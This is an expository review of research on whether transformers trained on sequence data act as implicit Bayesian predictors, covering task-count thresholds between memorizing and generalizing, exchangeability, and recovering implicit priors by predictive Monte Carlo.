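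The exact estimator under a broad prior is hard to calculate, so Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler problem. The true distribution of rates was always one of 2, 5 or 10 candidates, which made the exact posterior average easy to compute. They chose candidates for which the exact estimator makes sizeable errors, and the difference between the transformers' estimates and the exact ones was small compared with those errors.

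On inputs longer than those in training, the transformer's answers no longer matched ordinary Bayesian updating. They were closest to the predictions of a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below one so that each observation counts for less. The best-fitting power was close to the training length divided by the test length. Cannella and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's design, which has no positional encoding and uses attention that averages over the data. Copying every observation ten times doesn't change the averages, so the outputs stay the same, but an exact Bayesian reasoner would treat the copies as new evidence and become more certain.

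In the coin example, suppose a network of this design matches the uniform prior on sequences of 32 flips and then receives 320 flips with 50 heads. It would treat them like 5 heads in 32 flips and predict 6/34 = 0.176. A reasoner with the uniform prior would predict 0.158, but one with a Beta(10, 10) prior would also predict 0.176, since (50 + 10)/(320 + 20) = 0.176. At 3,200 flips, the matching prior would be Beta(100, 100). The prior that describes such a network would therefore change with the sequence length.

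Cannella and colleagues also prove that a single prior can work well for a wide range of unknown distributions. Their prior is a prior over priors, which generates a random distribution of accident rates by choosing a few possible values and random weights for them. For any distribution of rates below a known limit, the exact estimator under this prior has an average squared error only slightly above that of a statistician who knows the distribution. With n drivers, the excess shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, which is close to the fastest rate any method can guarantee. In simulations with 512 observations, a transformer trained on such a prior had lower error than a standard method that fits the distribution anew to each dataset.

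Next-observation predictions and point estimates don't fully describe a posterior. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to sample from the posterior over hidden quantities, such as regression coefficients. To check the samples, they trained a classifier to distinguish them from samples produced by an exact formula or a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it separates the two sets perfectly.

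| Model, on synthetic data | Transformer | Best of five standard approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Regression models | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 |

The transformer was closer to the reference than the faster standard approximations in all three cases, but for Gaussian mixtures the classifier could usually distinguish the transformer's samples from the reference samples. Posteriors for these mixtures have several peaks, which makes them difficult for other methods too. On 17 real datasets, the score for factor analysis rose to 0.751, perhaps because the real data differed from the synthetic training data. Reuter and colleagues trained their networks specifically to output posteriors, so the results do not show that a network trained only to predict the next observation represents a posterior internally.

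### How a transformer can compute these predictions

For coins, the number of heads h and the number of flips n are sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain everything in the data relevant to the prediction. Under the uniform prior, the function that turns them into a forecast is the rule of succession, and under the two-point prior it is 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + 4ⁿ⁻²ʰ).

Feder and Urbanke propose that transformers divide the work in the same way. An attention layer computes a weighted average of information from the positions it attends to. If it attends equally to every flip, the average gives the proportion of heads, and the weight on a marker at the start of the sequence can indicate the number of flips. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then convert these two numbers into a forecast. If this account is right, networks trained on different coin priors could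 use the same two numbers and differ only in the function that converts them into a forecast, which would encode the prior.

For a Markov chain, an attention head can find earlier occurrences of the current token and average the tokens that followed them, which gives the proportions needed for that transition row. Researchers have found heads that do this in trained transformers and call them statistical induction heads. A shared base also requires token frequencies from the whole sequence. For a mixture of families, the network would also have to add up how well each family predicted the data so far and turn the totals into weights.

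Feder and Urbanke describe this account as a hypothesis about their own networks. They measured only the networks' predictions, not their attention patterns or internal activations. Two networks could make the same predictions through different internal computations.

Gaussian processes need a different method, because no small set of counts summarizes the data. The exact mean prediction for a new input is

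μ = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y,

where Y contains the observed outputs, G the kernel values between pairs of observed inputs, k the kernel values between the new input and each observed one, and σ² the variance of the noise. I is the identity matrix. The difficult part is inverting a matrix whose size grows with the dataset. Kang and colleagues show that a transformer can avoid this by starting from a prediction of zero everywhere and improving it at each layer:

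new u(x) = (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σ κ(xᵢ, x) (yᵢ − u(xᵢ))

Here u(x) is the current prediction at x, κ is the kernel and η is a step size. Each observed point moves nearby predictions toward its own output, in proportion to the remaining error at that point. This is a form of gradient descent that adjusts the predictions inside the network while the weights stay fixed. Attention can compute the sum because it also combines information from other points according to their similarity to the current one. A second calculation of the same form, with k in place of Y, gives the variance. The final layers then convert the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of intervals, the output format that PFNs use.

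Kang and colleagues prove that, for suitable weights, the error in the mean and variance falls exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem shows that a transformer can represent the calculation but, as they state, not that ordinary training finds it. In their experiments on simplified transformers, whose weights had a structure similar to the construction, error fell as they added layers and used narrower intervals.

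The construction also helps explain why some networks work on larger datasets than they trained on. The largest safe step size shrinks as the dataset grows, so a step that works for 128 points can make the calculation diverge with more. Dividing the attention weights by their sum, as standard transformers do, largely removes this problem. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks on 64 to 128 points. The error rose sharply outside that range without the division, but stayed stable from 40 to 200 points with it. However, larger datasets still need more steps for the same accuracy, and the number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can take.

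### Where gaps remain

The hidden encoding shows most clearly what shallow networks fail to do. A network must first count which tokens follow which, then compare the counts to identify tokens that share a letter or digit, and only then combine those tokens' data. Feder and Urbanke suggest that each of these stages needs its own layers.

The two-layer networks made little use of the hidden structure. After 1,024 tokens, their losses were 0.143 and 0.134 bits above that of a predictor that knows the source. The exact predictor's loss was only 0.038 bits above, while that of a Bayesian predictor with a simpler prior, which treats all 16 rows as independent, was 0.124 bits above. A shallow network trained on data from a prior with hidden structure can therefore perform about as well as a Bayesian predictor whose prior ignores that structure, although similar losses do not prove that the two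 make the same predictions.

Training one two-layer network on four times as many sequences helped little, reducing its gap to exact Bayesian prediction after 1,024 tokens from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the number of sequences for an eight-layer network reduced the gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, which suggests that further training could reduce it more.

After 256 tokens, even the eight-layer networks had gaps of 0.025 and 0.022 bits, about ten times as large as after 1,024 tokens. At that stage, many encodings have been ruled out but many remain plausible, so an accurate prediction requires averaging over those that remain. Across all 1,024 predictions, the gaps added up to 9.6 and 8.5 bits, compared with more than 100 bits for the two-layer networks that had trained on fewer sequences.

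## How the number of training tasks decides which prior is learned

Most of the networks described so far trained on a new task in every sequence, so their training data had only one natural prior. When training reuses a limited number of tasks, a network could learn either a prior that covers only those tasks or a broader one that also covers similar tasks not in its training data.

Suppose researchers draw two coin biases from the uniform distribution, get 0.2 and 0.8, and generate every training sequence from those two coins. The two-point prior on 0.2 and 0.8 then describes the training data exactly, while the uniform prior describes the distribution they drew the biases from. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls a Bayesian predictor with the first kind of prior the memorizing predictor and one with the second kind the generalizing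 predictor.

For any finite number of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so an ideally trained network would match it. Real networks match it only when the number of tasks is small.

### Two estimators for linear regression

The main experiment comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector w of eight regression coefficients. Before training, they drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M vectors at random and generated up to 16 examples, each with a new random input x and an output y = wᵀx plus noise of variance 0.25. They trained a transformer to predict each output from the earlier examples and the current input, minimizing squared error.

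Every sequence had new inputs and new noise, so only the vectors repeated. The standard training run used 128 million sequences, or 2 million per task when M is 64 and about 3,900 per task when M is 32,768.

Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean. Both predictors first estimate the coefficients and then predict ŵᵀx for a new input x. The memorizing predictor averages the M training vectors, weighted by their likelihood:

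ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that vector wᵢ makes on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² = 0.25, if one vector's squared errors add up to 1 more than another's, its weight is e⁻², or about 14%, of the other's. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator.

The generalizing predictor uses the normal distribution from which the vectors came. Its posterior mean is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the coefficients toward zero:

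ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, and y contains their outputs. This formula does not use the training vectors.

Suppose each task has a single coefficient, the training tasks have slopes 0.5 and −1, and a new task has slope 1. If the first example is x = 1, y = 1, ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and approaches 1 with more examples. The memorizing predictor estimates 0.499 and cannot exceed 0.5, the largest slope in its prior.

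As M grows, the training vectors fill the space of probable tasks more densely and the two predictors become more alike. This happens slowly in eight dimensions, so their predictions still differ clearly over a wide range of M.

### Where the threshold lies

Raventós and colleagues tested each network on new sequences from its training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks made nearly the same predictions as the memorizing predictor. They were nearly optimal on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones.

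With more than 64 training tasks, the network began to shift from the memorizing predictor toward ridge regression. It did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but had a higher loss on the training tasks, the loss it was trained to minimize.

The change was gradual as the number of tasks M increased, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by adding training data. They doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences while keeping the tasks the same. The extra data brought networks closer to the memorizing predictor when M was below a point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and closer to ridge regression when M was above it. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps.

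They also tested tasks partway between two training tasks, scaled to a typical length. With 32 training tasks, the network did no better than the memorizing predictor on these. With 1,024 it did better, though still worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint.

The threshold depends on the network and on how researchers train it:

- Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold consistently as Raventós and colleagues raised it over three orders of magnitude. It also made the predictions worse overall.
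- Depth raised the threshold in a small network that started with four layers and a width of 64. The small network's own threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.
- Width, meaning the number of values that represent each position, also raised the threshold in the small network. It had no effect in the standard network, which has eight layers and a width of 128.

These results fit the idea that memorizing many tasks takes capacity. A larger network can memorize more tasks before it switches to the broader solution, up to the size at which something other than capacity becomes the limit.

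Regression problems in higher dimensions were harder and needed more training tasks, but the threshold only about doubled each time the dimension doubled. In a 12-layer network, it was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so the memorizing predictor gets much worse at new tasks. With about a million training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor moved further from it as the dimension increased.

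The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew regression vectors from a cap of a sphere, meaning all directions within some angle of a central one, and tested the network on vectors pointing almost the opposite way. Networks trained on narrow caps failed, but those trained on caps extending at least about 120 degrees from the centre succeeded, regardless of the dimension. The successful networks predicted well on tasks that had zero probability even under the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

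### Two readings of "non-Bayesian"

The title of the paper by Raventós and colleagues calls this kind of learning "non-Bayesian", yet ridge regression is what a Bayesian with a normal prior would use. The text specifies that the network is non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". In that sense, a network is Bayesian only if it uses the prior that generated its training sequences. A network above the threshold does not, since it predicts as if tasks that never occurred in training had some probability. Raventós and colleagues were challenging the latent-concept account by Xie and colleagues.

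Wurgaft and colleagues prefer to ask under which assumptions a network's predictions are Bayesian. Above the threshold number of training tasks, the predictions are Bayesian with respect to the normal distribution the tasks were drawn from. This claim is not empty, because the prior was fixed in advance rather than chosen to fit the predictions, and the match held for both familiar and new tasks. The match covers only posterior means, because the network outputs a single number for each prediction.

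The first reading refutes one argument for a single implicit prior, which is that minimizing the training loss determines the prior. In this experiment the memorizing predictor minimized the training loss, but the network learned something else. Under the second reading, the network could still have a single implicit prior, because one prior describes its predictions on both sides of the threshold. Researchers would have to infer that prior from the network's behaviour, because the training data alone would give the wrong answer.

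Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network has a built-in tendency toward ridge regression, whatever the tasks, by repeating the experiment with vectors drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal one. Ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for such vectors, and above the threshold the network matched the new best predictor. It had apparently learned the general shape of the distribution from a finite sample of tasks.

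Neither reading settles the cases between 64 tasks and the threshold, where the network matches neither predictor. The network may remember the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled this with a prior that replaces each training vector with a narrow normal distribution around it, and they chose the spread that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than this blurred memorizing predictor, which rules out one family of single priors for the intermediate range but leaves many others.

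### Generalizing first, memorizing later

The predictor a network matches can also change during training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a two-layer transformer of 2.65 million parameters, again using eight coefficients and up to 16 examples, but with a noise variance of 0.125. Separate copies were trained on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and one was trained on unlimited tasks.

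At the end of training, networks with up to 128 tasks approximated the memorizing predictor, and those with 362 or more approximated ridge regression. Networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between. This threshold is far below 2¹⁴, probably because the network was shallower and wider and the training settings differed. No single number of tasks therefore marks the boundary across setups.

With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks' loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor, a pattern researchers call transient generalization. This loss was lowest after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. Aswadi and colleagues found both the threshold and the transient phase in posteriors they recovered from data the networks generated.

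To see whether behaviour on familiar tasks changed too, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training. All the sequences came from one task that was in every training set. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied, and one of the two leading directions corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. When there were few training tasks, the networks' predictions moved straight to those of the memorizing predictor. The more tasks there were, the more the predictions veered toward ridge regression on the way.

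Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which each candidate solution has an approximate cost after n training samples:

cost = n × loss + λ × ln n

The solution with the lower sum of loss and complexity terms has the higher posterior probability. Here λ measures a solution's complexity and is roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can be more probable early and a more accurate one later.

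Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 per sample but raises λ by 20. The simpler solution is then favored until n is about 20,000. If memorizing lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 250,000. Adding tasks delays the switch because it narrows the gap between the two predictors' losses and raises the complexity of memorizing.

Carroll and colleagues' measurements support most of this account. The loss gap shrank as the number of tasks grew, and the estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose past that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour began. Beyond 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, which the account does not predict. They suggest that the networks trained on more tasks than this may have memorized them incompletely. The account's formula also comes from Bayesian inference, whereas these networks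 were trained by gradient descent.

### A weighted combination of the two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off to derive a formula for the network's predictions. They tested it on linear regression, a classification problem, and a balls-and-urns problem, which extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. An urn holds up to 16 types of ball in unknown proportions, and the network predicts the next ball from the earlier draws. The memorizing predictor averages over the urns from training, while the generalizing predictor counts each type and adds one, much like the rule of succession.

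Their formula predicts that the network's output will be a weighted average:

prediction = ω × memorizing prediction + (1 − ω) × generalizing prediction

ln(ω/(1 − ω)) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity as the size in bits of the predictor's code and any data it has to store, compressed together. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's complexity usually stays the same.

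The first term on the right represents evidence from training, and the power 1 − α makes it grow more slowly than the number of steps. The second term represents a preference for simplicity. If memorizing is the more complex option, this preference dominates early in training and ω is small. The evidence eventually outweighs it, and ω rises toward 1.

Only α, β and γ are free parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for each configuration of network and data, using 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted on 80% of the combinations of training length and task number and tested on the rest. Across 72 configurations, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions in linear regression. In the urn problem the rank correlation was 0.97, and in classification the average agreement was 0.92. The fitted weights also closely followed a direct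 measure of how near the network was to each predictor.

In three of the classification configurations, the compressed sizes gave the wrong preference, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five to correct it. The formula also does not apply at the very start of training, before the network resembles either predictor.

Widening the feed-forward layers increased memorization, which the formula represented as a smaller penalty for complexity. This increase is consistent with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger versions of their small network.

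### Whether the weights depend on the context

Wurgaft and colleagues call their model hierarchical Bayesian, which could suggest that the network has a single prior that mixes a memorizing part and a generalizing part. As with the mixed coin sources, the weights on the two parts would then change within each sequence, shifting to the generalizing part if the examples fit none of the training tasks.

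The weights in their formula, by contrast, are posterior probabilities given the training data, and depend only on the number of training steps and the set of training tasks. A network at a given point in training therefore has one value of ω, which applies to every sequence and every position within it.

The coin shows how much this matters. Suppose a network gives equal weight to the two-point prior's prediction and the uniform prior's prediction. The table compares this fixed average with the mixture prior from earlier, whose weights start out equal but change with the flips:

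| Data | Fixed weights | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 32 flips | 0.188 | 0.193 |
| 50 heads in 320 flips | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| 500 heads in 3,200 flips | 0.178 | 0.156 |

Under the mixture prior, the weight on the two-point prior eventually falls to nearly zero as evidence against it accumulates, while the fixed average keeps that weight at one half even when the evidence is overwhelming. Such a fixed average generally matches no single prior, because its predictions at different points in a sequence are inconsistent with each other.

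If the formula describes trained networks correctly, a network partway between memorizing and generalizing does not predict from a single prior. The good fit does not establish this, because Wurgaft and colleagues did not compare their fixed weights with weights that change within a sequence, and they fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. They leave open how a network weights the two solutions when it predicts.

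The two versions should be easy to distinguish. With 64 training urns, eight types of ball and a sequence of 256 draws, the memorizing predictor loses an average of at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits over the whole sequence compared with a predictor given the urn's proportions. The generalizing predictor loses an average of about 16 bits because it must estimate the proportions from the draws. A mixture prior would therefore typically shift the odds toward memorizing by a factor of about a thousand within a single sequence, whereas under the formula the odds would stay the same.

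Transient generalization is indirect evidence against a mixture prior. A reasoner that gave equal weight to a memorizing part and a generalizing part would lose at most one bit per sequence compared with the better of the two, so it could do well on training tasks without getting much worse at new ones. Even a tiny weight on the generalizing part would grow quickly on a new task. With the noise variance of 0.125 that Carroll and colleagues used, a memorized vector that misses one output by 2 has its likelihood cut by a factor of e¹⁶, or about nine million, relative to a vector that fits the output exactly. Yet their networks' loss on new tasks rose to that of the memorizing predictor. At least by the end of training, these networks seem not to have kept the broader prior in a usable form.

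### Why there is a threshold

Researchers disagree about whether networks above the threshold would eventually memorize if training continued. Raventós and colleagues argue that insufficient training does not fully explain the threshold. When they trained the small network on eight times as much data, its threshold did not move. With up to 1,024 tasks, the time the small network took to get closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled the time. With more tasks, the network instead kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

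They also averaged the weights of two networks, one trained on a finite set of tasks and the other on unlimited tasks. When the finite set had about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network's loss was almost as low as the originals'. With fewer tasks, its loss was much higher, which suggests that the two networks had learned different kinds of solution.

Wurgaft and colleagues reject the conclusion that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalizing predictor. In their own linear regression runs with many tasks, the network approached both predictors, but it approached the memorizing one faster. They expect it to eventually become closer to the memorizing predictor than to the generalizing one, although this might take very long. In the urn problem, they trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million, compared with 100,000 steps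 in their main experiments. Both networks crossed over to the memorizing predictor, but later than the formula predicted.

According to the formula, the crossover time, when a network is equally close to both predictors, grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The M^0.47 pattern describes an earlier moment, when the network is closest to ridge regression, so the two results are consistent. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors have almost the same training loss, the predicted crossover time approaches infinity, and the network would keep generalizing for any realistic amount of training.

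The crossovers also depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, the networks' progress toward the memorizing predictor levelled off early. Gradually lowering the rate brought them closer to full memorization, but small changes in the schedule could remove this gain. Carroll and colleagues had also expected the networks always to move from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor eventually, and they could not determine why this did not always happen. They list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the network's ability to change among the possible reasons.

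Later work suggests that speed and capacity both play a part. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds. The first depends on whether memorization or generalization develops sooner in training. Memorization slows down as the number of tasks grows, while the part of the network that generalizes takes about the same time to form regardless. The second threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity to represent different tasks and retrieve them reliably. More training could move the first threshold but not the second, so the two sides of the dispute may each be right about a different range of task counts.

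*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a threshold of the first kind for documents generated from a finite set of topics. The extra loss from not yet knowing the topics precisely is about half the number of parameters that describe them, divided by the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the data needed to memorize them equally well. Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and the memorized one later replaces it. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. Trained transformers followed the predicted curve, which had no fitted parameters.

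A simplified transformer with linear attention has a sharp threshold that researchers can calculate when tasks have many dimensions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold lies where the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions, even when some directions are more common than others among the training tasks, and regardless of the tasks used for testing. For eight coefficients, this would mean eight tasks, compared with hundreds or thousands in the full transformers. Linear attention cannot compute the exponential weights that the memorizing predictor needs, so this threshold may have a different cause.

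## What an implicit prior is and how to recover it

The comparisons so far have been between a network's predictions and those of priors that researchers chose in advance. If the network matches none of them, it might have some other prior or no prior at all. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition of an implicit prior and a way to recover it from the predictions.

### Whether the claim is trivial

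Any network that predicts each symbol from the previous ones defines a single joint distribution over whole sequences. For example, the probability it gives to heads, heads, tails is its probability of heads at the start, times its probability of heads after one head, times its probability of tails after two heads.

One objection is that if a task can be any rule for predicting the next symbol from the past, every network has an implicit prior. That prior gives probability one to the network's own rule, so it reproduces the predictions perfectly but explains nothing. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) start from a mixture over such general rules, which they call "deliberately broad". The claim that a network has an implicit prior becomes informative only when they restrict the tasks.

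For coins, the obvious restriction is that a task is a fixed bias. A prior over biases is then the network's implicit prior if, for every sequence with h heads in n flips,

network's probability of the sequence = average of θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ over biases θ drawn from the prior

The right-hand side depends only on h and n, so the network's joint distribution must be exchangeable, the same for every order of the flips. Many predictors fail this test within three flips:

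| Predictor | Heads, heads, tails | Heads, tails, heads | Prior over biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Uniform |
| Two-point prior | 0.0800 | 0.0800 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| Fixed equal average of the two predictions above | 0.08169 | 0.08167 | None |
| 0.8 for the side in the lead, 0.5 after a tie | 0.080 | 0.050 | None |
| 0.68 for a repeat of the last flip | 0.109 | 0.051 | None |

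The predictor that favours whichever side has come up more often ignores the order of past flips, but no prior would produce its predictions. Removing a transformer's positional encodings therefore doesn't guarantee that it has an implicit prior. The fixed average discussed earlier, for networks partway between memorizing and generalizing, also matches no prior, but the mismatch is so small that a rough test would miss it.

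De Finetti's theorem is the converse, that any exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences of flips is produced by exactly one prior over biases. The bias is the fraction of heads in the infinite sequence, so it is a property of the data and not an extra assumption. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to much more general observations. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the theorem to state that in-context learning on independent examples is Bayesian if and only if the model's sequences are exchangeable.

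Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, call their own application of the theorem to sequence models "tautological". Exchangeability does guarantee a prior, but a trained network can easily fail to be exchangeable, because exchangeability requires its predictions after every possible history to fit the same prior.

Training a network on exchangeable data does not guarantee that the network has an implicit prior either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes that the process generating the data is exchangeable, which gives the data a prior whatever the network. The theorem gives the network a prior only if the network's own joint distribution is exchangeable, a property that Baker and colleagues call in-context exchangeable to keep it separate.

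The theorem also requires sequences of unlimited length. Suppose you draw both balls from an urn with one red and one blue. The two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but every prior over a fixed proportion of red gives some probability to drawing the same colour twice, which is impossible here. A transformer with a maximum context length defines only finite sequences, so the theorem is an approximation for real networks, though a good one when the context is long.

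The prior in the theorem is unique, so a network's predictions have at most one implicit prior over biases. A mixture of priors counts as a single prior. Evidence that a network holds a set of priors therefore has to come from something other than a single stream of next-symbol probabilities.

### Tasks in which order matters

The last predictor in the table has no prior over biases, but it has one over a larger class of tasks. It behaves like a Markov chain that repeats the last flip with probability 0.68. Its probability for a sequence depends only on the first flip and on how many times each transition occurs. The sequences HHTH and HTHH have the same first flip and the same transitions in a different order, so the predictor gives each a probability of 0.035.

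A process with this property is Markov exchangeable. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved the matching theorem in 1980. If the process also keeps returning to its starting state, exactly one prior over transition matrices produces it. For the last-flip predictor, that prior puts all its probability on a single matrix. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to tasks in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols.

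So a network has an implicit prior only relative to a class of tasks. As the class widens, a prior becomes easier to find but less informative, and once the class includes every rule, the objection holds.

For text, nobody has a class as natural as biases or transition matrices, and reordering the words in a sentence changes its probability. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) still uses the theorem to argue that language models capture a document's topics, which depend less on word order than syntax does. Ye and Namkoong apply exchangeability to larger units, such as question–answer pairs on one subject. A standard transformer still marks each unit's position, so it may treat their order as relevant. To reduce this effect, Ye and Namkoong tried shuffling the training data, penalizing order dependence, and changing which positions can attend to each other. Changing the attention pattern worked best.

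### Why matching predictions may not identify a prior

In the earlier example with two regression coefficients, a Gaussian and a spike-and-slab prior gave the same mean prediction but different predictive distributions. Raventós et al. and Carroll et al. compared networks with reference predictors by squared error, so their comparisons could not have distinguished the two priors in that example.

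Log loss solves the problem in this example but not in general. The predicted probability of heads on a coin's next flip is the posterior mean of the coin's bias, so even the full predictive distribution gives only the mean of the posterior. Falck and colleagues also note that one-step-ahead predictions do not identify the distribution over a coin's bias, but whole generated sequences do.

How much data it takes to tell two priors apart depends on the priors. Under any prior over biases θ, the probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ, known as the prior's nth moment. Predictions for the first n flips depend only on the first n moments. For example, the uniform prior has the same first three moments as a prior that allows only the biases 0.211 and 0.789, with equal probability. A reasoner with either prior therefore makes identical predictions for the first three flips, however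 they land. The predictions first differ on flip 4, where, after three heads, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other prior gives 0.778.

After 50 heads in 320 flips, the predictions are 0.158 and 0.211. All the moments together determine the prior, so a network's predictions contain enough information to identify it if the sequences are long enough. Aswadi and colleagues' own method uses only predictions, although they describe comparisons of predictions as fragile. Such comparisons are fragile when they rely on short contexts or averaged errors, but not when they use the predictions as a whole.

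### Recovering a posterior from generated data

The method uses an idea that *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) develops from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob. Someone who had seen every flip of a coin, past and future, would know its bias, so uncertainty about the bias comes from not having seen the remaining flips. A statistician can simulate those flips from the predictive distribution, calculate the bias from the observed and simulated flips together, and repeat. If the predictor is Bayesian, the calculated biases are draws from the posterior.

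Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1. With a standard normal prior, the posterior for the mean is normal, centred on 1.84 with variance 1/11. They drew a new observation from the predictive distribution, added it to the data, updated the prediction and repeated this for 1,000 steps. Each run settled near a different value, and the distribution of these values over many runs matched the posterior almost exactly.

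Each simulated observation has to be added to the data before the next one is predicted. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.176. If 450 more flips were simulated at that fixed probability, nearly every simulation would end with a frequency of heads close to 0.176. With updating, an early streak of heads raises the probability of heads on later flips, so the final frequencies vary more between simulations. As the simulations get longer, the standard deviation of these frequencies approaches 0.064, the standard deviation of the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

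The prediction changes within a single run, but its average across runs stays the same. If flip 33 lands heads, the next prediction is 7/35 = 0.2, and if it lands tails, it is 6/35 = 0.171. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.176. This is the martingale property, and it ensures that simulating data from a model adds no information about the real coin.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the procedure, under the name predictive Monte Carlo, to trained transformers. Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone had introduced it for other statistical models. It works as follows:

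1. Choose a prompt. An empty prompt leads to the implicit prior, and a prompt with data leads to the implicit posterior.
2. Sample the next observation from the network's predictive distribution and append it to the sequence.
3. Repeat step 2 for N observations.
4. Estimate the task from the completed sequence, including the prompt.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for R separate sequences, and treat the R estimates as draws from the prior or posterior.

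The estimate in step 4 depends on the problem. For coins and urns, it is the frequency of each outcome. For regression, the researchers supply random inputs, the network generates only the outputs, and a least-squares fit gives the coefficients. For Markov chains, the estimate comes from the transition counts, with one added to each to handle rarely visited states.

This method doesn't require access to the weights or internal activations. It therefore suits the kind of network that Wei, in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, describes as Bayesian by construction in the ideal limit, even though such networks never explicitly represent a posterior. The method takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 continuations of 450 flips require 450,000 predictions.

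The recovered prior belongs to the trained network and may differ from the prior that generated its training data. Baker and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The first is that frequencies in a finite sequence only approximate their long-run values, and longer continuations reduce this error. The second is the network's departure from the ideal predictor, which remains however long the continuations are. To tell the two apart, they also ran the procedure on the exact Bayesian predictor, which has only the first error.

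### When the result is not a posterior

The steps above produce a histogram from any sequence model, including one with no prior. The histogram's meaning depends on the model's joint distribution. If that distribution is exchangeable, the histogram represents a posterior over biases. Fong and colleagues show that the histogram still has a useful meaning under a weaker condition, the martingale property. Predictions that satisfy this property converge along almost every simulated sequence, and their limits average to the current prediction. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of these limits a martingale posterior. When the predictor is Bayesian, it equals the ordinary posterior.

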